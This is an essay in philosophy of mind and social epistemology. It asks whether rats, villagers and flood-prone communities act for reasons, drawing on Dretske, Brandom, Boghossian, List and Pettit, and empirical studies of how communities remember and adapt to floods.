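A rat in a cage can get food by pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. The rat's brain already has a state that occurs when the light is on, but that state affects pressing only after training.

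*Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) illustrates the two kinds of cause with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. In the same way, the light triggers today's press, and the past connection between the brain state and the light explains why the state now triggers pressing. A villager who has learned from losses to move her goats when the river turns brown would also act for a reason, even if she could not state it.

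Dretske denies that natural selection can do the same. The gut bacteria that respond to lactose as a sign of maltose, for example, merely inherited that response. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, a school admits to one classroom only children who can already read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. To explain that, we have to know how the child learned. Similarly, floods that destroy low houses explain why most of the remaining houses are raised, but not why any particular house is.

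Karen Neander objected that selection does more than sort existing variants. By making some variants common, it affects which new variants can arise later, so it can help explain how any individual came to have a complicated trait. If she is right, Dretske needs another reason to exclude the bacterium, perhaps that it did not change its own wiring.

Because Dretske's account makes reasons depend on history, it also has a strange consequence for duplicates. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it into an exact physical copy of him. Suppose the lightning produces a copy of the villager with the goats, on the morning the river turns brown. The copy walks to the pasture and moves the animals. On Dretske's account she does so for no reason, because none of her brain states has acquired a function through learning. Dretske accepted this consequence,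 but the original and the copy move the goats by exactly the same process. If only the original has a reason, it is hard to see what that reason contributes to her action that morning.

Dretske answers that her reason explains how she came to be wired that way, not what moved her muscles. But this exposes a deeper problem, which is that the representation seems to come too late to explain the wiring. The brain state's correlation with brown water explains the new wiring in step 2, but the state represents brown water only after step 3. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske fails to get representation by combining correlation with function, although he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

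False alarms are a further problem for Dretske's account. Suppose the water turns brown before every flood, but nine times out of ten no flood follows. Moving the goats takes the villager one day's work, and losing them would set her back forty. Each move therefore saves her four days' work on average, at the expense of one, so the habit is worth learning. Yet brown water does not indicate a flood in the strict sense of step 1. Dretske could say that it indicates an increased risk of flooding, but then she has made no mistake when the river stays low, and it is hard to say what would count as a misrepresentation.

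### Rust, parrots and reports

Robert Brandom thinks that no reliable connection between a sign and a response is enough. A piece of iron reliably rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones, but it has no idea that anything is wet. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he develops the point roughly as follows:

1. Iron responds reliably to wetness without applying a concept of it.
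2. A parrot that has learned to squawk "that's red" at red things also responds reliably, but this doesn't make the squawk a thought about red.
3. A person who reports that something is red knows what follows from the report, what it excludes and what would support it.
4. Applying a concept, and so believing something for a reason, requires this grasp of inferences.

For Brandom, this grasp belongs to a social practice. People who make a claim commit themselves to its consequences, and others can ask what entitles them to it.

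Suppose a boy on the bank shouts "Flood coming!" whenever the river turns brown. A bell on a float could give the same warning. According to Brandom, the boy makes a claim only if he can do more than give the warning. He should be ready to conclude that the low barns will get wet, avoid adding that the river will stay down, and hesitate if he hears that a dyer upstream has emptied her vats.

The weakest point is the move to step 4. The examples of iron and parrots show that reliable response isn't enough, but they don't show that only participants in a conversation have what iron and parrots lack. The rats in the devaluation experiments combined what they knew about a lever with what they later learned about the food. That is much more than iron does, though nobody can ask a rat to defend its conclusion. Brandom distinguishes the awareness that animals have from the understanding of concept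 users, so he can accept these results. But if he grants that a rat puts two facts together and acts accordingly, the remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call those facts the rat's reasons.

### Taking one thing to support another

Someone who understands a claim perfectly well may still arrive at it without reasoning. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian describes a habitually depressed man. Whenever he thinks that he is having fun, he goes on to think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought regularly causes the second, but he doesn't infer one from the other. Boghossian's argument runs as follows:

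1. Inferring is something people do, and we can hold them responsible for doing it badly.
2. One thought can regularly cause another without any inference.
3. What is missing in such cases is that the person takes the first thought to support the second and draws the conclusion because of that.
4. Inference therefore requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion.

If so, Hume's traveller infers nothing when he stops at the river, and neither does a villager who simply feels every April that the water is coming. But a villager who counts forty floods in forty years and concludes that another will probably come is making an inference.

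The usual objection goes back to Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue. Suppose a villager believes that the snow is melting early and concludes that the flood will come early. On Boghossian's account, she must take the early melt to support her conclusion. If taking it that way is just having a further belief, that an early melt makes an early flood likely, she now has two premises. She must then take both premises together to support the conclusion, which gives her a third premise, and so on. In Carroll's dialogue, a tortoise keeps Achilles writing down premises in this way for months.

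Boghossian replies that taking one's premises to support a conclusion consists in following a rule, such as "when the snow melts early, expect an early flood", rather than in accepting an extra premise. But people often follow a rule by noticing that their case falls under it and concluding what to do. That looks like another inference, which would require following another rule, and so on. Boghossian is inclined to treat rule-following as something we can't explain in simpler terms. This stops the regress but makes it harder to say why a dog whose expectations fit a pattern isn't following a rule.

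Hilary Kornblith thinks it is a mistake to demand this much of a thinker. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he argues that biologists already need a notion of knowledge to explain how animals cope with their surroundings. On his view, animals know things when they form true beliefs reliably, and they don't have to examine those beliefs. For example, a plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure a fox from its nest, and checks whether the fox is following. If it isn't, the bird may come closer and try again. We can explain this by what the plover believes about the fox, without supposing that the bird has assessed any evidence.

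Kornblith also doubts that reflection is as useful as philosophers assume. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. If people are so often wrong about their own reasons, looking inward is a poor way to check them. In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith also argues that requiring reflection leads to a regress. If no belief is acceptable until one has reflected on it, one must also reflect on the beliefs used in that reflection, and so on without end.

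These are good arguments against making reflection a condition of knowledge. They are weaker against Boghossian's account of inference, because the plover may know where the fox is without having inferred anything. Kornblith also assumes that the animal has beliefs, so he need not say that the riverbed or a plant knows anything.

### Reasons without language

Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez think that creatures without language can have reasons, though of a limited kind. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can have its own reasons for acting without having concepts for them. On her account, the same perception must be able to lead to different responses, depending on the animal's intentions. The animal must also be able to separate means from ends, so that if one means fails, it can try another for the same end.

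In her 2003 paper, Hurley uses "islands of practical rationality" to mean that an animal may be able to act for reasons in some situations but not in others that seem very similar to humans. An experiment by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson gives a possible example. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and the dish it chose went to another chimpanzee. The animals kept pointing to the fuller dish, so they kept getting fewer sweets. When numerals replaced the sweets, chimpanzees that had learned numbers pointed to the smaller number and got more.

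Bermúdez's *Thinking without Words* (2003) distinguishes several levels of rationality. At the lowest, an animal has a fixed tendency that is good for its fitness, but it makes no decision. At a higher level, it chooses among actions its surroundings offer. At the highest level available without language, it chooses because of what it believes each action would bring about, and it can even do something like logical reasoning. For example, an animal that has learned that gazelles leave a waterhole when a lion is there can go from the lion's presence to the gazelles' absence. It doesn't need a word for "not" to do this, because it already recognises presence and absence as opposites.

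Bermúdez thinks such an animal can't consider whether its evidence is any good. To think about a thought, one has to hold it in mind as an object, and he argues that this requires putting the thought into a sentence. On his view, the animal has reasons for action, but only creatures with language can assess reasons. His argument relies heavily on the claim that only a sentence can make a thought available in this way, which is difficult to establish.

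Another worry is that these descriptions are too generous. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives the example of a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. We might say that it wants the fly and thinks that flicking out its tongue will get it. Most people would stop saying this if we found a single, simple mechanism connecting the fly's position to the tongue's movement. Hurley and Bermúdez can accept this, because a creature that tries different means to the same end is unlikely to depend on one such mechanism.

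### Three villages that cart on the same day

Suppose three villages on similar rivers have all carted their grain uphill on the same date for forty years. In the taboo village, custom forbids leaving grain on low ground after a certain feast day. Children learn the rule by being scolded, and nobody connects it with the river. The record village carves the date of each flood into a beam and uses these dates to decide when to cart. The snowmelt village knows that melting snow causes the flood, so it decides by watching how far the snow line has retreated up the mountain. The three methods have always agreed because the forty springs have been so alike.

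People in the taboo village do respond to reasons. A girl who moves a sack because her elders forbid leaving it there can give that as her reason, and Brandom and Boghossian could both accept it. But her reason concerns the ban, not the river. The table shows whether each village has a reason that concerns the flood.

| Account | Taboo village | Record village | Snowmelt village |
|---|---|---|---|
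| Leibniz | No | No, it only imitates reason | Yes, if looking for causes is enough |
| Hume | Custom, with little observation | Custom, with careful observation | Custom, with a longer chain of causes |
| Dretske | No, if scolding taught the custom | Yes, if experience taught them what the notches mean | Yes, if experience taught them what the snow means |
| Brandom | No | Yes, if they can defend the date | Yes, if they can defend the explanation |
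| Boghossian | No | Yes, if they take the notches as support | Yes, if they take the melting as support |
| Kornblith | Only if they believe that low grain gets lost | Yes | Yes |
| Hurley and Bermúdez | No, if the feast always triggers the same response | Yes, if they choose the date to keep grain dry | Yes, on the same condition |

Kornblith's row is about knowledge, which need not amount to rationality. Dretske's answer for the taboo village depends on how the children learned. If they learned to move the grain because it spared them a scolding, the sight of the feast came to guide them because it indicated angry elders. The flood may explain why the ban exists, but it played no part in training the children.

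An observer could tell the villages apart by what they do when something changes:

| What happens | Taboo village | Record village | Snowmelt village |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snow melts three weeks early | Carts on the usual date, too late | Carts on the usual date, too late | Carts early |
| Someone secretly recuts the notches two weeks later | Carts on the usual date | Carts too late | Carts on the usual date |
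| The elders lift the ban | Stops carting | Carts on the usual date | Carts on the usual date |
| Families move to a river that floods only after autumn rain | Cart in spring | Start a new record | See no reason to cart in spring |

The last row is a version of Leibniz's point about the Pole. The families who know about snow can see that nothing in the new valley would cause the old pattern. But they can't infer from what they know that water will come in October, so they may lose their first harvest along with everyone else.

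How the record village uses its notches matters as much as having them. Suppose that from some year on, every flood comes 21 days early. If the villagers always cart ten days before the earliest flood on the beam, they lose grain once. If they cart ten days before the average date, the forty old notches keep the average so late that they lose grain for more than forty years. On Boghossian's account, the villagers infer the date from the record in both cases, so those who use the average are still reasoning, though badly.

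None of these changes proves that the villagers take their evidence to support anything. A shepherd who had simply come to feel that water is near whenever the lower slopes turn green would also cart early in a warm spring. A better test is to weaken the support without changing what the villagers have experienced. Suppose they learn that the man who cut the notches was often drunk and guessed half the dates. Someone who relied on the notches as evidence should become less sure of the date, while someone who had only formed an association would probably stay as sure as before.

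Even people who do reason can fail this test. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave participants false scores on a task that involved telling real notes from invented ones. The experimenters later explained that the scores were false, but participants given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores did. So if the villagers remain just as confident after hearing about the drunkard, they may once have inferred the date and since forgotten that their inference relied on him.

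A real village could use all three methods at once. The children obey the ban, one elder reads the notches, and a shepherd watches the snow. If the elder changes the date of the ban whenever the notches give him reason to, most villagers respond only to the ban, but its date depends on his judgement about the river.

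## Whether a community can be the agent that learns

If one elder reads the notches and everyone else obeys the ban, we could say that the elder has learned about the river or that the village has. It seems more natural to credit the village if the knowledge would outlast the elder. We can stipulate that an invented village keeps its customs, but real communities can forget theirs.

### Czech settlements after seven great floods

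Where people build after a flood gives some idea of what they have learned from it. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied new settlements in what is now the Czech Republic. They picked seven great floods of the Vltava between 1118 and 1845, six of them worse than a once-in-a-century flood. They then measured how high 1,293 towns and villages stood above the nearest watercourse. Each had been founded in the 25 years before one of these floods or the 50 years after it.

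For about 25 years after a flood, founders chose higher sites than before. Over the next 25 years, they chose sites about as low as those from before the flood. A larger sample showed no clear change after that. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations.

The researchers measured how high villages were built, though, not what people remembered, and they mention another possible explanation. Later founders may have known about the flood and decided that having water nearby was worth the risk. This would explain why people built low, but not why they first went uphill and then came back. Someone in 1500 with a complete record going back to 1118 would have known of three great floods in 383 years, and Laplace's rule would have given a 1.0% chance of another in the next year. The flood of 1501 would have raised this to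 1.3%, and fifty quiet years would have lowered it to 1.1%. Changes this small would hardly persuade anyone to found a village further uphill, so the founders seem to have relied on recent experience rather than the whole record.

Some of the other results are less clear. The rest of the country was meant to be a control, but new settlements there moved uphill even more than those in the Vltava basin. Fanta and colleagues think this is because many of the floods hit most of Central Europe. They may be right, but then the study has no unaffected region for comparison. They also looked at 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones. Over the centuries, the share inside the zones grew in the years before floods but not in the years after them, and the two periods did not differ significantly overall.

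Each village in this study was founded only once, so no village changed how it chose a site. If anything learned and then forgot, it was the population of founders, many of whom lived centuries apart and never chose their sites together.

### A second flood within living memory

Communities can do much better when the next flood comes soon. In *Adaptation to flood risk* (2017), Kreibich, Di Baldassarre and colleagues compared eight pairs of floods, each pair in the same region. These are six of them:

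| Region | Years | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine, Germany | 1993 and 1995 | 5, then 5 | €767 million, then €256 million |
| Elbe and Danube, Germany | 2002 and 2013 | 21, then 14 | €14.6 billion, then €6–8 billion |
| Bangladesh | 1998 and 2004 | 1,050, then 730 | $5 billion, then $2.2 billion |
| Vietnam | 2000 and 2011 | 481, then 89 | $500 million, then $209 million |
| Mozambique | 2000 and 2013 | 800, then 136 | $541 million, then $30 million |
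| Spain | 1962 and 2000 | 815, then 5 | €375 million, then €65 million |

Kreibich and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of floods in which the second did less damage, so the figures don't show that communities usually learn. In some pairs the second flood was also weaker. The 1998 flood covered 68% of Bangladesh, for instance, and the 2004 flood only 40%.

The Elbe and Danube are better evidence. The second flood was more than twice as severe as the first, in 2002, according to one index, yet it did about half the damage. Between the two, the state of Saxony alone set aside more than €800 million for flood defences, and the number of dyke failures in Germany fell from 131 in the first flood to 30 in the second. Households can also react quickly. On the Rhine, they more than doubled their precautions, such as securing oil tanks, in the thirteen months between two floods there.

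Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, then assembled 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts, which included failures as well as successes. Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs. But of the 18 pairs where the second event was more severe, it did less harm than the first in only two. On the Danube in Germany and Austria, damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion although the peak flow rose by about a third. In Barcelona, damage fell from €33.6 million to €3.5 million although the second storm was heavier.

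In seven pairs, the second event was far more severe than the first, and it nearly always did more harm. A cloudburst in Malmö in 2014 overwhelmed the sewers and cost €66 million, compared with €6 million for a storm a few years earlier. Communities apparently prepare for roughly what they have already experienced. Levees and sewers contribute to this pattern, because they work up to the level engineers designed them for and may fail above it.

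These findings are compatible with what happened in the Czech lands. The paired events were 16 years apart on average, so most people who dealt with the second one could remember the first.

### Floods every year and floods once a century

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, built forgetting into a model of an imaginary town. One number, M, stands for the community's awareness of flood risk. Each flood raises M by the fraction of the town it destroys, or by half that if people respond by raising their levees, the banks that keep the river out. Between floods, awareness decays:

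dM/dt = −0.05 M

where t is in years. Half the awareness is gone after 14 years, 71% after 25 years and 92% after 50.

We can use this formula to compare a river that destroys 0.4% of a town every year with one that destroys 40% of it once a century. Without levees, average awareness is 0.08 on both rivers. On the first, awareness is still 0.078 just before a flood. On the second, it is highest in the decades after a flood, when the town doesn't need it, and has fallen to 0.003 by the time the next flood comes.

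Bangladesh is a real case of the first kind. Kreibich and colleagues attribute the high awareness there to yearly flooding. In 1984 the geographer Bimal Kanti Paul described how farmers on the Jamuna flood plain distinguish *barsha*, the ordinary yearly flood, from *bonna*, a destructive one. They welcome the *barsha* because it waters and enriches their fields, and choose their crops to suit it.

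Bangladesh's experience with ordinary floods did not protect its people from extreme ones. A flood in 1974 killed about 29,000 people, some forty times as many as a flood of similar size in 2004. The country had yearly floods before both, so yearly experience alone can't explain the difference. Between the two floods, Bangladesh invested heavily in disaster prevention, with help from abroad, and by 2004 its forecasters could give 72 hours' warning.

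Levees can replace frequent, moderate floods with rare, catastrophic ones. In the model of Di Baldassarre and colleagues, a town that can't afford levees floods at every high water, but the damage is moderate, and the town eventually settles at a fairly stable distance from the river. A town with cheap levees builds them after its first flood. The small floods stop, people forget the danger and move closer to the river, and the rare flood that overflows the levees is a catastrophe. The levees also leave the river less room, so each metre of levee raises high water by half a metre.

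The same thing seems to have happened at Occhiobello, on the Po in Italy. Its population grew as the levees got higher, until a levee failed in 1951 and many people left. The authorities then built higher levees, and the population began to grow again.

Building levees can still be worthwhile. In the model, the town with cheap levees grows most, despite the catastrophes, if levees lose only 5% of their height in 200 years, but it grows least if they lose half. Di Baldassarre and colleagues assumed that communities forget, so the model doesn't prove that they do. They based this assumption partly on interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90% of whom named earlier floods as the main source of their awareness, while only 5% mentioned official information.

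The model also gives the whole town a single memory. This is a convenient simplification, and Di Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that real towns contain groups with different resources and interests. But it assumes that a community can learn as a single agent, which is what we want to find out.

### Where the learning is

Suppose an epidemic kills everyone in the village over forty. If the survivors no longer cart their grain in time, the village's learning was in the people who died. If they still cart it on the right date because the ban or the carved beam survived, much of the learning was in the custom or the record.

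Fanta and colleagues think that knowledge of great floods is mostly of the first kind, and that chronicles don't change what ordinary people do. This goes further than their evidence, because they did not compare places that had records or flood marks with places that had neither. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* describes 16 floods in two years, of which only the Magdalena Flood stayed in public memory. One possible reason is that German towns recorded the water's height with marks and plaques on well-known buildings, though people can remember a flood and still build beside the river.

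Customs can also improve without anyone understanding them better, as Maxime Derex and colleagues demonstrated in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). They asked people to make a wheel roll down a sloping rail as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub, since closer weights make it easier to turn, and on their balance, since more weight on one side can give it a push at the start.

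In fourteen chains of five people, each participant had five attempts, and the next person in the chain then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chains, but people late in a chain were no better than people at the beginning at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster. In another fourteen chains, participants also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. The theories didn't lead to faster wheels. A typical theory covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited it tended to understand that factor better and the other one worse.

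The experiment shows that a practice can improve while the theories behind it don't. Improvement may still require intelligence, because the participants knew their goal and could tell which arrangement had been faster. They also got an exact speed after every attempt, whereas a village gets one flood a year, and if it raises its floors and moves its sheds in the same year, nobody can be sure which helped. The chain produced a better wheel than its first member did, but hardly anyone would say that the chain wanted a fast wheel. The improvement was in the arrangement of the weights, which one person after another had altered.

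Knowledge can also be spread among people who depend on one another. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins describes how a navigation team on an American naval ship worked out its position near land. Some sailors measured the directions of landmarks, another recorded the measurements, and another drew the lines on a chart. No single sailor did the whole calculation. The village would have a similar system if a shepherd reported the snow line, an elder worked out the date from it, and a third person rang the bell. The village would need all three to get the grain uphill in time, though each could know very little about the others' work.

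This is the best case for saying that the whole community has learned something. But it doesn't yet make the community an agent, since the parts of a digestive system also achieve together what none achieves alone, and a digestive system isn't an agent.

### What a group needs to be an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what else is required in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They start with agents in general. An agent needs three things:

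1. It has states that represent how things are.
2. It has states that specify how things should be.
3. It can act on these states, so as to change its surroundings when they are not as they should be.

Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. It represents where the cylinders are, has the goal that they should stand, and acts when one falls over.

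For List and Pettit, a group agent is a collective that itself holds beliefs and goals and acts on them. Its members produce those beliefs and goals, usually by agreeing to act together and following some procedure, so the group needs no separate mind. To act on them as an agent would, the group must be fairly consistent. If it believes both that the dyke is safe and that the dyke is about to collapse, nobody can tell what the group should do next.

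People who take the intentional stance might call a village an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its behaviour well. List and Pettit take a similar view, but they also ask how a group could form beliefs consistent enough to be worth attributing to it, since voting does not guarantee consistency.

### A committee that votes on a dyke

Suppose a village has a committee of three that looks after the dyke. They agree to raise it only if a flood is coming and the raised dyke would hold. If no flood is coming, the work would be wasted, and if the dyke would fail anyway, they should spend the time moving animals. The members judge the matter as follows:

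| Member | A flood is coming | The dyke would hold | Raise the dyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. But if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that a flood is coming, that the dyke would hold, and that it should not raise the dyke. Together, these views contradict its own rule. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the same problem in courts where several judges decide a case together.

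Replacing majority voting with another way of counting doesn't help. Consider the statements "a flood is coming", "the dyke would hold" and "we should not raise the dyke". Each has exactly two supporters, so any rule that depends only on the number of supporters and treats all statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. If the committee accepts them, it contradicts itself as before. If it rejects them and has to take a position on everything, it does no better, because it then holds that no flood is coming, that the dyke would fail, and that it should raise the dyke anyway.

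List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002. When questions are connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent views the members might have, count all members equally, treat all statements alike, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views. So a group that must stay consistent can't just add up its members' opinions on each question.

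To be consistent, the group has to give something up. It could let Anna decide everything, but then it would no longer count its members equally. It could instead accept a statement only when more than two thirds of its members do. Fewer than a third would then disagree with any one accepted statement, so at least one member must agree with all three, and the statements can't contradict one another. But a group with this rule will often have no view. In a committee of three, "more than two thirds" means everyone, and Anna, Boris and Clara don't all agree on any of the statements.

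List and Pettit find it more promising to treat some statements differently from others. The committee could vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow. It would then raise the dyke, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and leave the dyke alone. But then it would have no view about the flood when it decides about the animals.

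Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, independently of the others. If a flood is coming and a raised dyke would hold, a committee that votes on the premises raises the dyke 61% of the time, compared with 49% for one that votes on the conclusion. But if a flood is coming and even a raised dyke would fail, the committee that votes on the premises wrongly raises it 17% of the time, compared with 11% for the one that votes on the conclusion. Which method is better depends on whether wasting the clay is worse than leaving the dyke too low.

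### Minutes, averages and new evidence

The committee might also settle its questions one at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding. If it first accepts that a flood is coming and then that a raised dyke would hold, it has to raise the dyke. If it accepts that a flood is coming and then refuses to raise the dyke, it has to conclude that a raised dyke would fail, although two members think it would hold. If it accepts that a raised dyke would hold and then refuses to raise the dyke, it has to conclude that no flood is coming. The members have the same opinions in all three cases, so what the committee believes about the river depends on the order in which it votes.

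A committee like this is consistent, but that last route is a very poor way to find out about a flood. A sensible committee would notice the problem and reopen one of the earlier questions. List and Pettit discuss a procedure of this kind, in which the members take provisional votes, look for contradictions, and decide together what to change.

Averaging probabilities creates another problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose Boris gives an early flood a probability of 20% and Anna gives it 80%, so their joint probability is 50%. Then the water turns muddy, which is three times as likely before an early flood as before a late one. If they apply Bayes' rule to the joint probability, it rises to 75%. If each of them applies it separately, Boris goes to 43% and Anna to 92%, and their average is only 68%. So a committee that averages its members' opinions doesn't update by conditionalisation,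 even if every member does.

The committee can avoid this by multiplying the members' odds and taking the square root, or the cube root if there are three members. Boris's odds of 1 to 4 and Anna's of 4 to 1 then combine to even odds, and the result after the muddy water is 75% whether they combine their odds before or after taking it into account. Statisticians call such a method externally Bayesian. But when there are more than two possibilities, the committee's probability of an early flood can depend on how finely it divides up the alternatives.

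### Is there anything besides the members?

An individualist will object that the committee does nothing its members don't do. Anna, Boris and Clara vote, a clerk writes down the result, and labourers carry the clay. Kirk Ludwig argues in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) that we can explain what it means to say a group did something together in terms of what its members did, without adding another agent.

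List and Pettit agree that the group's views depend entirely on its members and how they are organised, but they deny that its view on a question depends only on the members' views on that question. Suppose a second committee also votes on the premises, and one member accepts both while the other two reject both. As in the first committee, one member wants to raise the dyke and two don't, but only the first committee raises it. Someone deciding whether to plant the field behind the dyke would get the wrong answer by asking the first committee's members whether they thought it should be raised.

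The individualist can reply that this person should also have asked about the premises and the voting procedure. That is correct, so List and Pettit haven't found anything that a complete description of the members would leave out. Their case is that the group's view can guide its next decision, and can survive after Anna has left and someone else has taken her seat. In the same way, a complete description of a villager's nerve cells might leave nothing out, but we would still say that she believes a flood is coming.

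Lars Moen makes a sharper objection in *Eliminating Group Agency*, which is that members can vote strategically. Boris thinks a flood is coming, but he doesn't want to raise the dyke. If the committee votes on premises, he can say that no flood is coming. Clara agrees, the committee rejects the first premise, and the dyke stays as it is. If we treat the committee as an agent, we will say it left the dyke alone because it believed there would be no flood. But the real explanation is that Boris lied to get the result he wanted. Moen concludes that we understand such groups better without the idea of group agency.

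This is a good objection to taking a committee's stated reasons at face value, but it is strongest when each vote affects only one decision. If the committee also uses its view about the flood to decide whether to move the animals, Boris's lie leaves them on low ground, which he doesn't want either. The more decisions depend on the same recorded view, the more a member stands to lose by falsifying it. So a group that uses its views consistently has some protection against such manipulation, though a member who cares only about the dyke can still lie.

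### Which flood communities qualify

The Czech founders weren't a group agent. They had no procedure for choosing sites together, and no shared view of the river that anyone could have held them to. Each family or landlord either reacted to a flood or didn't, and the rise and fall in the height of new settlements resulted from these separate choices. Group agency is even more clearly absent where floods changed the stock of houses by destroying some and leaving others, because no household adjusted anything.

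The village in which one family raised its floor and the neighbours copied it learned more successfully than the Czech founders did, but its learning was also the joint effect of many separate adjustments. Suppose the households now start building small banks around their own fields. Each bank saves its owner two sacks of grain a year but pushes water onto the next field, where it destroys three. Every household is right to build a bank, given what its neighbours have done, and every household ends up one sack worse off. Even if they all know this, nobody is in a position to decide that the village should stop as long as the households only adjust separately. A group agent that held both "we want to lose less grain" and "our banks make us lose more" would have to do something about it.

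The village with the shepherd, the elder and the bell-ringer comes closer to being a group agent. Together the three represent the state of the river and act on it. Whether they form a group agent depends on how they respond when something goes wrong. If the bell rings too late and they meet to work out why, they have at least the beginnings of a shared view that they can correct. If each goes on doing his part, they are more like an alarm system than an agent.

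The clearest real examples are probably the Dutch water boards, some of which date from the thirteenth century. A board collects its own taxes, inspects its dykes and orders repairs. It can hold a view about the river in its records, act on that view, and keep it after every member has died or retired. A community's memory of floods could plausibly outlive the witnesses in this way. National governments can do something similar. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* follows Swiss flood policy through two centuries of severe floods.

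However, a community can be a group agent without learning. A board could hold consistent views and act on them, yet ignore every flood that showed its dyke design was wrong. Conversely, households that copy their neighbours can, over forty years, get better at living with a river without forming a group agent.

A community can also be a group agent about one thing but not another. Suppose the committee finally makes the correct decision to raise the dyke, because it has learned how high the river can rise. Over the next thirty years, one family after another builds a house on the dry land behind the dyke, until half the village lives below the level of the river without anyone having decided that it should.
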